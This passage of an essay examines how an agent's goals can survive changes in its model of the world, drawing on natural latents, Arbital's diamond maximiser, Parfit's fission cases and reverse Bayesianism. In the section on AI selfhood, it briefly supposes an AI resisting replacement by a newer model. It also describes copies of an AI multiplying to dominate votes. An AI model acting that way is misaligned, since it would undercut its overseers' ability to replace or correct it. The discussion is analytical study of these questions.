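Suppose Carol learns from a new model that the coin contains iron and that she can use a magnet to decide how each toss lands. The new model agrees with the old one about every toss made without the magnet, so it adds up to normality. The theorem still applies to those tosses, but Carol now also has to think about tosses made with the magnet.

If she sets every toss in the first batch to heads, redundancy fails, because that batch no longer contains any information about the bias, which still governs the second batch. If she instead encodes a random 1,000-bit message in heads and tails and repeats it in the second batch, mediation fails, because the batches share 1,000 bits that the bias doesn't explain. The natural latent is now the message. Temperature would have a similar problem if someone could sort fast molecules from slow ones.

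This matters if Carol's goal was about the bias, for example if she wanted a coin with as strong a tendency towards heads as possible. In a long run of ordinary tosses, the coin's tendency and the share of tosses that land heads are almost the same number. The theorem identifies a natural latent only up to relabelling, so two variables count as one concept if each determines the other. With the magnet, a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. Its tendency is still 0.5 but its share of heads is 1, so Carol has to decide which of the two she wanted to maximise.

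Smiles and health are a simpler case, because each determined the other until the new drug appeared. A model that made the same predictions about the earlier patients would certainly contain the concept that combines them, but it would not show whether the agent should keep valuing smiles or health.

Perhaps an agent could avoid this by learning its concepts from more varied situations. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) deals with mixtures of several distributions, such as tosses of coins from different mints. It proves that if a variable stays approximately natural when the proportions of the mixture change, it is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. A commenter on the theorem hoped that a concept of redness learned from things such as cars would apply "out of the box" to red ink if someone discovered ink later. It might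 if the new object resembles the old ones, but the proof covers only distributions in the mixture, which did not include tosses under the magnet.

Wentworth and Lorell suggested that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will survive into future theories. This seems right for the parts of the world that the old theory already predicted correctly, provided the new theory explains everything those parts have in common. That may be enough for an agent that only observes, but an agent that has just found a magnet also needs concepts for what the magnet lets it do.

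### Models that almost agree

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the two agents' predictions match exactly. Two agents can make nearly the same predictions without having nearly the same natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell, who had hoped to prove otherwise, give a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

Two agents consider a random million-bit message, X₁, and the output, X₂, of a channel that is supposed to copy it. The first agent thinks the channel almost certainly works, with only a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the output is unrelated noise. The second agent reverses these probabilities. The divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, which is small compared with the length of the message. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole message, with a redundancy error of less than a billionth of a bit,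 while the second agent's is empty, so their concepts differ by a million bits.

One commenter thought this was appropriate, because a short but decisive experiment can overturn a whole way of describing something. That is a fair defence of natural latents as an account of learning, but it is less reassuring for an agent with a goal, because discovering a new action can also overturn its way of describing things. Carol's old model may have given a tiny probability to a fair coin landing heads a thousand times in a row. With the magnet, she can make this as likely as she wants. In the 2025 discussion, the reply to questions about approximate agreement was that a different version of the theory, based on Solomonoff's idealised method of prediction, tolerates small disagreements.

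Neural networks have a similar problem. In 2025, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that two models can have very close output distributions and still represent their inputs in dissimilar ways. Their proof covers a family of models that includes common language models.

Another comment on *Natural Latents* pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining, a difficulty that would remain even with exact agreement. For example, someone may care whether a patient is in pain, even though no single set of readings determines this. If neither part of the data is enough to recover the variable, it isn't redundant, and another agent can predict all the readings without having the concept.

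### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* (2025) addresses a similar question about whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski's review of the paper, also called *Condensation*, compares the theory to organising notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has labels for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching label. The aim is to minimise the text the clerk has to fetch, whatever the visitor asks.

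*Elementary Condensation*, by Kirchner (2026), has a small example. A fair coin decides whether three words will be about animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. If each word has its own notebook, answering a question about the first two words requires reading 2 + 2 = 4 bits. But the two words share a topic, so they contain only 3 bits of information. A better system has one notebook for the topic, labelled with all three words, and a one-bit notebook for each word that records which of the topic's two words it is. The same question then requires reading 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits, and every other question also requires reading as few bits as possible.

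Eisenstat proved that if two systems are both this efficient, their concepts correspond. Someone who has a notebook from one system, along with every notebook in that system whose labels include all of its labels and more, can work out the contents of the matching notebook in the other system. A weaker version holds for systems that are nearly this efficient. Gillen and Chiang (2026) showed in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case, in which one notebook holds everything the observations share.

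The theory also has gaps. Demski points out that a perfectly efficient system doesn't always exist, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation is required. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples and discusses cases where concepts correspond only loosely. For example, two reasonable ways of summarising a random walk at different scales don't match concept for concept, but a few variables in one determine each variable in the other. A goal about one old concept might then have to become a goal about several new ones.

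Kirchner tested the scoring method on small language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, got 86 per cent of the way to the ideal score. An older method that finds broad patterns of variation did better than the autoencoder when the shared concept was which of 50 words came first. Kirchner did not test the theorem's prediction that two good systems find the same concepts.

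New actions can change which system is best. Suppose someone can now replace the second word with any of the four, and chooses at random. The second word no longer depends on the topic and needs its own two-bit notebook. If the topic notebook keeps its old labels, a question about the second word takes 3 bits instead of 2, so the topic should now be labelled with the first and third words only. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats concepts as ways of organising a record of experience, and describes it as normal for them to split, merge and change their boundaries as experience accumulates.

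In this case, relabelling the notebook is easy. But if an agent's goal was to collect texts about animals, it now has to decide whether "cat, hammer, dog" counts as a text about animals. The old texts never mixed animals and tools, and the most efficient way to file the new ones doesn't give the agent a reason to collect them.

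## Finding what a goal was about: diamonds, persons and copies

When a new model breaks up one of an agent's concepts, the agent could work out which things in the world the concept had picked out all along, and then look for those things in the new model. Similarly, someone who collects texts about animals and comes across "cat, hammer, dog" might ask what the collection was about. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* examines this idea using a deliberately simple goal. A diamond maximiser is an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the goal doesn't require defining anything as complicated as happiness.

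### What carbon consists of

Even this goal is hard to write down. The programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, which Arbital calls the problem of an unknown substrate. They can define a carbon atom by the six protons in its nucleus, and a proton as a combination of quarks, but quarks may consist of something else. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model, because they don't know how the model represents it.

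This problem of unknown representation is severe for AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that predict its observations. The programmers can compare a program's output with a webcam's pictures but have no general way to tell what anything inside the program stands for. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program predicts well because it simulates a universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation there and gets it to do the predicting. To count the diamonds near the webcam, someone would have to read the civilisation's thoughts.

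Suppose instead that the model is easy to read. Its programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics, so the model is a list of atoms. Each entry gives the atom's type (carbon is type 6) and the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four others of type 6. Then experiments reveal the nucleus. A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons, and would count those from then on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes finding a formula for it as an open problem. De Blanc's maps are a candidate of sorts, but they match whole states and don't look for carbon in particular.

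An agent that can consider only atomic models can't rebind its goal, and would end up like the robot that took the quantum world for a simulation on a classical computer. Arbital points out that the agent would behave exactly like one that believed in nuclei but cared only about carbon without parts. A possible world doesn't affect a choice if its probability is zero or if every outcome in it has the same utility.

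Rebinding brings up cases that the old model never distinguished. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds, so a chemist's model would class it as type 6. The agent must now decide whether it counts as carbon for making diamonds. Arbital compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter. People who have only thought of persons as wholes may learn that a mind has parts, such as empathy, planning and language, and that chimpanzees have some of these but not others. If they redefined "person" in terms of those parts, they would implicitly be deciding how much to care about chimpanzees.

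The question about carbon-14 would hardly have mattered to the old agent, because at most about one carbon atom in a trillion on Earth is carbon-14. But nuclear physics also opens new ways to make carbon. An agent that learned to fuse three helium nuclei into one nucleus of ordinary carbon, as stars do, could make far more diamond than before, since carbon makes up only about half a per cent of the ordinary matter in our galaxy. The old goal covers this action well, because carbon from fusion is the same as any other. The agent could also make carbon-14 by firing neutrons at nitrogen, but half of it turns back into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Whether this is worth doing depends on whether carbon-14 counts and whether a diamond has to last. The second question didn't arise when the agent thought atoms were permanent.

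Arbital suggests two ways for the agent to find diamond again after each change of model, if people can read the model. The agent could search for a description, such as atoms with six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, bonded in the right arrangement. Or it could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The two methods can give different answers for carbon-14. It has eight neutrons, so the description excludes it, but a diamond made from it could cause much the same pictures as any other. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would have to find them in the new model too, and its old definition may have described them as things made of indivisible carbon atoms.

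A commenter on the page objected that the problem is an artefact of the toy example, because no realistic designer would write a definition of "programmer" or "diamond" by hand. They said an agent would learn the word's meaning from experience, and could use the same learning process to find it again under the new physics. This is a good reason to doubt that an advanced agent would crash when it discovers the nucleus. It doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as the carbon in a diamond, because an agent that learned "diamond" from ordinary diamonds would have seen almost no carbon-14.

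### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* extends the principle of adding up to normality from observations to values, so that a new theory of what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. The main example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could despair because the universe contains no real heat, or they could reason that a bath is as warm as ever and value the motion as they had valued warmth. In that case they would still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter, so the theory "adds up to moral normality".

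The argument starts from the claim that the discovery alone can't make warmth worthless. Physics shows that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, but the idea that only basic ingredients can be valuable is a value judgement, which nobody has to accept. This seems right, but it also means that physics alone can't show that the moving particles are valuable. The principle therefore needs another reason for transferring the value of warmth to the particles.

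Arbital looks for that reason by comparing three agents. The first is confused because it has feelings about warmth and doesn't know how to fit them to the physics. The second has erased those feelings, and the third values the motion of particles. The second and third are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other, so wanting to be consistent doesn't determine which of them the confused agent should become. Arbital appeals instead to the intuition that it isn't very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. Most people would agree, but this intuition is most persuasive against giving up every value at once, and much less so against dropping one value among many.

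The principle also assumes that something in the new model corresponds to what the agent valued in the old one. Heat is an easy case because an object is hot if and only if its particles move fast. Pärnpuu calls such links between two descriptions bridge laws and contrasts them with cases where different physical states produce the same thing, as when a human and a chimpanzee both feel pain. The agent may then need a theory of pain to know which states count as pain. Arbital's example is a species that valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as one kind of warmth. After learning that the two have little in common, the species might keep valuing both or change its mind about one.

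Sometimes nothing in the new model matches what the agent valued. Scientists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone could have come to value caloric itself. Arbital advises this person to go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Someone who believed that goodness was whatever God wanted could do the same after losing faith.

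It's unclear how far back to trace a value before rebuilding it. In another of Arbital's examples, Alice believes in private property and then worries that nobody can own atoms. She could apply her belief to collections of atoms, since it didn't depend on a factual mistake, or she could start again from her feelings about ownership and reward. Many moral theories are incoherent or cruel, which is a reason to start again. But the belief that everyone has equal rights came partly from the belief that God created all souls equal, and a person who discarded every belief that came partly from a mistake might lose it. Arbital leaves the choice open, so two people who both follow the principle could reach different values.

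Finally, the principle is supposed to keep judgements normal, but it can do this only for outcomes about which people already had judgements. In a simple gas, the total energy of the particles' motion is

E = (3/2)NkT,

where N is the number of particles, T is the temperature and k is a constant. As long as the amount of gas stays the same, E and T rise and fall together, so a species that valued warmth might never have had to choose between them. Now suppose it invents a machine that concentrates heat. The energy that warms a trillion particles by one degree can warm a million of them by a million degrees. A species that cared about reaching high temperatures would want the machine, while one that cared about total energy would see no benefit in it. Both would have rescued warmth, and both would still prefer summer to winter.

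### Selves, other people and copies

Wei Dai argued that human values have a problem like the diamond maximiser's. In our everyday models, the self, other people and inanimate matter are basic kinds of thing, which they aren't in physics. A person can be selfish by treating whatever is marked "self" in the model differently from everything else. A machine that represents the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish. Pain raises a similar problem, because a person in an everyday model can be labelled with an amount of pain, and there is no such label among the particles.

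People can usually ignore this by keeping their everyday ontology, but Wei Dai doubted they could do so in a future where someone might have a vast number of copies or merge with others into a group mind. Copying and merging are new actions that separate things that have always gone together in a human life.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had already studied a case of this kind, in which a person divides in two. The idea came from real patients whose brain halves had been surgically disconnected. Psychologists can show each half a different question and get two different written answers, and Parfit wrote that these cases drew him into philosophy. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the argument in steps. You could survive if surgeons moved your brain into another body. People have lived on with half their brain destroyed, so you could also survive the transplant of one half. If surgeons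 put each half into a different body, the only difference is that there is an extra survivor, and that can't turn your survival into death. But the two survivors are different people, so they can't both be identical to you, because they would then be identical to each other.

Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, denied that the question "would it still be me?" must have a definite answer, or that the answer must matter. He later defended the view, summarised in *What Matters in Survival*, that we should care about psychological continuity and connectedness. These are links, such as memory and character, that accompany identity in ordinary life but not in every possible case.

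The difference affects what a selfish person should do. Suppose each half-brain transplant has an independent 60 per cent chance of success, and a dying patient can have one or both. If only identity counts, a double success is no better than death, so having both operations instead of one lowers the chance of survival from 60 per cent to 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent. If psychological continuity counts, one success is enough and a second does no harm, so having both raises the chance of survival to 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent. Before such operations existed, people with either kind of selfishness would have made the same choices.

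Parfit's view seems the better one here, since it's hard to believe that a patient should fear the second operation succeeding. But it doesn't settle how much two survivors are worth. If each will have a life worth 10, adding them gives 20, so a selfish person has a reason to become two people. Averaging them gives 10, which removes that reason. In many-worlds, an agent could at least divide its concern according to the weights of the branches, but the two survivors have no such weights.

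Voting raises the same difficulty for fairness. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a "fission-fusion monster", a humanlike mind that can divide and merge at will. If every copy gets a vote, the monster can win an election by dividing beforehand. In a town of 100 voters, a voter that made 100 copies of itself would control 101 of the 200 votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same objection to giving each running instance of an AI a vote, because power would go to whichever AI copied itself fastest. If the copies share one vote instead, a copy that wants to keep living its own life has almost no representation unless it merges back, and merging may be a kind of death for it.

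"One person, one vote" has given every adult a say. It has also kept people from giving themselves a larger say, because nobody could produce adult voters at will. Once people can copy themselves, the rule can't do both. A law might give a copy its own vote after 18 years of separate life, as we do with children. That could be a good compromise, but we couldn't find it by studying what "person" has always meant.

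### Giving AI systems a human self

AI systems already raise some of these questions. *The Pando Problem* points out that all the answers to "which individual?" coincide for a human, but not for an AI. If we read that the mountaineer Reinhold Messner reached the summit of Everest, for example, we don't ask whether his body or his mind got there. *The Artificial Self* lists several candidates for the individual in an AI's case, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its persona, a single conversation, and the whole series of related models. An AI that identifies with its weights might resist replacement by a newer model, while one that identifies with the series might see replacement as growing older. *The Artificial Self* also describes experiments in which telling an AI to adopt a different identity could change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

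Human rules of conduct may not carry over either. A person who suspects a swindle can refuse and explain why. If a chatbot does this, the user can often return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, knowing why it refused, while the chatbot has no memory of the first attempt. So an AI with the same goal as a human might do better to follow a fixed policy and explain less.

Kulveit (2025) worried in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* that people will make AIs fit the human notion of self. If a user assumes that a chatbot is an individual who fears being switched off, the chatbot tends to behave as one. This seems to confirm the assumption, and later behaviour grows closer to it. This seriously complicates finding out what a concept was about, because a mind that learns from how people describe it may come to match the description, whereas carbon-14 stays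 the same whether or not an agent calls it carbon.

Kulveit feared that designers could spread needless anxiety and competition across huge numbers of digital minds, and thought that even well-meaning advocates of AI rights might add to the problem by borrowing ideas from animal welfare or company law. Kulveit recommended looking for concepts that fit AIs better. Kulveit wrote the essay with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4, and warned readers not to take the model's Buddhist-sounding advice about selfhood as its real preferences.

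Readers of *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* raised good objections. One argued that a language model has only human concepts, so a self that dissolves from moment to moment is just another human idea. Kulveit admits this paradox in the essay. Another expected future AIs to have long-term memory and lasting goals, so the human notion of self might fit them fairly well. A third pointed out that legal personhood brings a place in the market and protections such as the right to a lawyer. These replies weaken the case that a human self is wrong for AIs, but they give no reason to think any one boundary is already correct, and the choice remains contested. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) proposes a "functional self" as the unit of moral concern in place of the reusable persona, and adds that two systems could have the same functional self and still be separate candidates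 for concern.

### Is there a right answer to find?

The case for a right answer is stronger than these puzzles suggest. Arbital recommends imagining that you had always known the truth and that nobody had ever told you to be upset by it. Someone who grew up knowing that heat is motion would probably value heat without being troubled by that fact. Similarly, people who grew up among copies might find it obvious how to divide a debt or an inheritance between them, for reasons we could discover now if we thought hard enough. Parfit's argument is a good example of such progress, since it starts from an operation that sounds impossible and gives people a reason to think differently about ordinary survival.

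If there is a right answer, could a machine find it from clear cases alone? *Implications of automated ontology identification* takes up this question as part of research on getting an AI to report truthfully what its model represents. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One program, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can label only an easy set of cases, E. Automated ontology identification is a method that finds a reporter with two guarantees:

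- Safety: it never answers yes when the true answer is no.
- Generalisation: it answers yes in at least one case outside E.

The safety guarantee means that the new yes is correct, so the programmers can add that case to E, train another predictor and find another reporter. They let the collection answer yes whenever any of its reporters does. No reporter gives a false yes, so the collection doesn't either. If the programmers can always find a suitable predictor, the process continues until it has covered every case, including ones that no human understands.

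*Implications of automated ontology identification* treats this as a reason to doubt that such a method exists, because extending even a factual concept can depend on values. The organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without the local licence. The organisers could sensibly adjust their categories in several ways, and they chose based on what they wanted the categories for. If the easy set contains only factual answers, it's hard to see where a machine would learn which adjustment people want. The essay doesn't claim to formally prove that the guarantees are impossible.

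Commenters thought the repetition was a distraction, because relabelling can't create information that wasn't in the original data. One suggested a simpler argument, in which two situations have the same easy cases but different correct answers for some new case. A reporter that must never give a false yes has to answer no to the new case in both. This restates the earlier argument about the number k. The reply was that the same reasoning would make it impossible to learn to tell cats from dogs using labelled photographs. But someone who trains a program to recognise cats accepts occasional mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that a reporter that is wrong once in 1,024 cases would make roughly 500 mistakes when labelling about half a million, and every later reporter would be trained on them. The objection therefore succeeds against the absolute guarantee, but not against learning that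 is merely reliable.

The debate also covered whether the guarantees presuppose a true boundary between yes and no. They do, since a reporter can't avoid a false yes unless there is a fact about which answers are false. One commenter said that assuming such a boundary for every case was already "the whole ball game". If someone takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and rebuilds it, there may be no fact about whether the same diamond is still in the vault. The commenter suggested that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in this case, and the AI could choose a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe. Another commenter pointed out that the argument starts with questions that have objective answers, then raises cases where the question no longer has a clear meaning, which should have been excluded at the start.

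Excluding them removes the paradox, but someone has to recognise them. For example, a surgical robot might turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy because every organ would work, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog would be harmless, and so would turning the diamond into its mirror image. To determine that the mirrored dog is no longer "healthy" but the mirrored diamond is still "in the vault", the reporter needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds. Stuart Armstrong's alternative is to extend a goal step by step as the model changes, which at least lets people supply this information along the way.

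### Many answers, or none

The case for many equally good answers is clearest where everyone agrees on the facts. A blog post called *Ontological Crises* (2018) imagines an AI whose programmer believed that only people who exist now matter morally. The programmer thought in terms of Newton's physics, in which "now" is the same everywhere, and has since died. The AI learns relativity, according to which observers moving at different speeds disagree about what is happening now in a distant place. For speeds far below that of light, the disagreement is about

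vd/c²,

where v is the difference in speed, d is the distance and c is the speed of light. In a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, the Earth's rotation alone shifts "now" by up to about four years in each direction every day. If the AI used its own "now", people there could start to matter in the morning and stop by the evening.

The post describes five other solutions. The AI could adopt one standard frame of reference for everyone, count only people whose birth it could in principle have observed by now, or count everyone whose birth it can no longer affect. It could also decide that date of birth is morally irrelevant, or guess what the programmer would have wanted after giving up the original view. Using the AI's own "now" fits the programmer's words most closely, but some of the others may better fit the purpose behind them. All six seem odd in some way. Learning more physics wouldn't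 help the AI choose, and two copies of it could reach opposite decisions about sending a spacecraft while agreeing on all the facts.

Someone who believes in a right answer can reply that the programmer's view was a mistake and that relativity only exposed it. That may be true of this view, which the post doesn't endorse either. The reply is less convincing for copies and votes, since few people would give up the idea that voters should be equal just because it doesn't say how to count copies.

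Wei Dai raised the bleaker possibility that there is no acceptable answer. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they would accept a translation of their values only if it followed from some principle. But evolution built our everyday models piecemeal, so perhaps no principled translation exists. We may do no better than the change-collecting robot, which crashed. People could then feel that nothing mattered without having misunderstood the physics.

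One reader replied that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few, because requiring normal behavior in familiar situations rules out so few of them. If several translations fit equally well, whether the problem has many solutions or none depends on whether an arbitrary choice is acceptable. It seems more reasonable to accept one than to stop caring about people. Countries similarly choose a voting age and hold elections, even though no argument shows that 18 is exactly right.

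## Leaving old preferences unchanged when new possibilities are discovered

When several extensions of a goal fit about equally well, an agent could leave its old preferences unchanged and form new ones only about what it has just discovered, instead of trying to find the right extension. A change that keeps every comparison between old options is called a conservative extension. Economists and philosophers study such changes in the theory of awareness growth, which happens when someone first considers a possibility.

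Suppose you know that a cinema is showing either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If it occurs to you that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, you split each old possibility in two, which philosophers call refinement. If it occurs to you that the film could be a drama, you add a possibility, which they call expansion. The standard Bayesian theory of learning, which represents beliefs as probabilities, covers neither case. It describes how to rule out possibilities as evidence arrives, so the set of remaining possibilities can only shrink.

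### States made from acts and consequences

Savage's decision theory takes the list of possible states as given. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, construct the list from the acts and consequences the agent knows about. A state is an assignment of one consequence to each act. For example, a doctor who has two drugs, and thinks each will either cure a patient or not, has four states to consider:

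| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Cure | Cure | No cure | No cure |
| Drug B | Cure | No cure | Cure | No cure |
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With m acts and n consequences, there are nᵐ states. If the doctor hears of a third drug, there are 2³ = 8 states. If she instead learns of a third consequence, such as a cure that leaves the patient deaf, there are 3² = 9.

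Both kinds of discovery have happened. Syphilis was a new consequence of sex for Europeans after the discovery of the New World. The nuclear chain reaction was a new act, but people already knew its main consequences, electricity and explosions. Karni and Vierø also cover newly discovered links between old acts and old consequences (the old actions with unrecognised results described earlier). French doctors in Panama, for example, stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. They knew about yellow fever but didn't know that the bowls bred the mosquitoes that spread it.

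### Keeping the old odds

Suppose the doctor learns about deafness and gives the five new states a total probability of 0.2. The four old states now have to share 0.8. Karni and Vierø's rule is that they keep their old proportions, so their probabilities fall from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. State 1 is still twice as likely as state 3. In general, for each old state s,

P_old(s) = P_new(s) / P_new(all old states).

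If the doctor later learned that neither drug could cause deafness, ordinary Bayesian learning would return her to exactly the beliefs she started with. Karni and Vierø therefore called their rule "reverse Bayesianism". The same rule applies to a new link, which gives a positive probability to states that had none. Ordinary Bayesian learning can't make that change, because it never raises a probability of zero.

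The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get. Karni and Vierø replied that Bayesian theory doesn't determine the probabilities people start with either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the doctor still needs to assign the new states a probability.

The rule restricts beliefs even less when the discovery is a new act. When the doctor hears of drug C, state 1 splits into one state in which all three drugs work and another in which only A and B do. The probabilities of these two states must add up to 0.4, but they could be 0.39 and 0.01 or the other way round. If every state splits in the same lopsided way, the rule allows the doctor to be almost certain that drug C works or almost certain that it fails.

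Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2020), in *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism*, added an assumption they call act independence to close this gap. They needed it to work out how a safety regulator should respond to discoveries about a company's activities. The assumption treats acts as separate experiments, so the result of one gives no information about the result of another. If the doctor learns that drug C works 75 per cent of the time, every old state splits in the ratio 3 to 1, and state 1 becomes two states with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. When a new consequence is discovered, it is enough to know how likely each act is to produce it.

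This is convenient, but the doctor's original beliefs already violate act independence. Drug A works with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and drug B with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so if they were independent, both would work with probability 0.42 instead of 0.4. The difference is small here, but it would be large for two drugs that attack the same bacterium, since they would tend to succeed or fail together. The assumption is more plausible for the coin-collecting robot, because finding coins in one room usually gives little information about the next.

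"Act independence" has a different meaning in a March 2012 version of Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism*, where it is an axiom that links an agent's preferences before and after a discovery. The motivation is that people's preferences about satisfying basic needs don't change. The axiom is about what the agent wants, whereas Chakravarty and colleagues' assumption is about what the agent believes. In the published version of *Reverse Bayesianism*, the axiom that links preferences is called invariant risk preferences.

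### What happens to the utilities

The condition of invariant risk preferences requires an agent to rank gambles over old consequences as it did before the discovery. Suppose the earlier traveller, who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, finds Bangkok as good as a gamble with an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. If she then learns of Dubrovnik, she should still find Bangkok and the gamble equally good, so Bangkok stays halfway between Cardiff and Amsterdam on her utility scale.

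A second axiom, awareness consistency, requires the agent to keep its old ranking of acts whose results differ only in the old states. Karni and Vierø proved that an agent who satisfies both axioms, along with the usual ones for expected utility, keeps its old odds and has a new utility function that agrees with the old one on every old consequence, apart from the choice of scale. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) report in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later found that awareness consistency makes the axiom about gambles redundant.

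The new function therefore extends the old one, like the functions u_k in the earlier proof, and the axioms do not limit the utility of Dubrovnik.

This can affect choices between old acts too. Suppose the doctor gives a cure a utility of 10, no cure 0, and a cure with deafness k. Before the discovery, drug A was worth 7 and drug B was worth 6. Now suppose that only drug A can cause deafness, that it does so with probability 0.2, and that drug B would cure 60 per cent of the patients whom drug A would deafen. Then

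EU(A) = 10 × (0.32 + 0.24) + 0.2k = 5.6 + 0.2k

EU(B) = 10 × (0.32 + 0.16 + 0.12) = 6.

Drug A is still better if k is above 2, but drug B is better if it is below 2. The doctor may therefore switch drugs even though she has kept every preference the axioms require her to keep. She still prefers a 70 per cent chance of an ordinary cure to a 60 per cent chance of one, but drug A no longer offers that gamble.

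Experiments on whether people keep their attitudes to risk when they discover new possibilities give mixed results. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), Karni and Vierø cite a test by Ma and Schipper that gave no reason to reject the axiom that these attitudes stay the same. They also cite an experiment by Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, in which people's attitudes to risk changed after they dealt with a situation whose possibilities they didn't fully know. Ma and Schipper suggested that these people may have suspected more surprises were coming, in which case the experiment measured their feelings about the unknown.

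The axiom is a reasonable requirement of rationality only if the old consequences were described in all the detail that matters. Suppose the traveller learns that air pollution varies between cities and that Bangkok has a lot of it. She might now prefer Amsterdam. "Going to Bangkok" covered several outcomes that differ in ways she cares about, and after splitting it up she may see that she had overrated it. A real agent can't be sure that its old outcomes won't split like this, as the robot's experience with the varnished floor showed.

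Most research on awareness growth is about beliefs and sets aside whether old preferences should stay the same. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson explicitly take an agent's basic values as given. But the objections to keeping the old odds are relevant to values too, because they concern the general idea that a discovery should leave old attitudes unchanged.

### Discoveries that are evidence about old possibilities

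Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives the example of someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposed to be working late. The person suspects an affair. Then another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party, which the person hadn't considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, and this change in the odds between two old possibilities is not irrational.

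A defender of the rule could retreat to a weaker one. Suppose the probability of an affair was 0.8 and that of friendship was 0.2. Afterwards, the party has a probability of 0.5, an affair 0.4, and friendship without a party 0.1. Friendship has overtaken the affair, by 0.6 to 0.4. But if we set the party aside, an affair still has a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Steele and Stefánsson call this weaker requirement Awareness Rigidity:

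P_new(A | T) = P_old(A),

where T stands for everything the agent used to consider possible. They leave open whether a rational agent could violate it when awareness grows by expansion.

They reject Awareness Rigidity for refinement. In the cinema example, suppose you think a thriller and a comedy are equally likely. You then realise that the dialogue could be easy or hard. You know the owner is rather simple-minded, so you think there is an 80 per cent chance that the dialogue is easy. You also associate easy dialogue with thrillers, so you put the chance of a thriller at 70 per cent if the dialogue is easy and 30 per cent if it is hard. Your probability for a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Awareness Rigidity would have kept it at 0.5, because T covers every possibility in a refinement.

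A new action can have the same effect. If the doctor hears of a drug that kills fungi, she may realize for the first time that the illness could be fungal and come to doubt both of her old drugs. But under Karni and Vierø's rule for new acts, the probability that neither old drug works should have stayed at 0.1.

Steele and Stefánsson consider the reply that you already knew about the owner, so you should have expected a thriller all along and have only corrected sloppy reasoning. They answer that you couldn't make the inference until you had thought about the difficulty of the dialogue. Another reply is that awareness first grows without changing the old odds, and ordinary learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to explain because no new evidence arrives. They accept that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible in the restricted settings its supporters had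 in mind, and that it holds whenever a discovery is irrelevant to the comparison. An agent would have to judge that relevance for itself, so it can't apply the rule automatically.

Karni and colleagues have also relaxed the original model, which assumed that a discovery never rules out an old state. In their example, an injured athlete thinks a painkiller gives an even chance of competing next month instead of next year. Without it, the athlete will certainly wait until next year. The athlete then learns that the drug is so addictive that anyone who takes it will compete next year at best, and perhaps never again. The relaxed rule preserves the odds among old states that are still possible, but it has no odds to preserve in this example because only one old state is still possible.

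### Two cases that look the same

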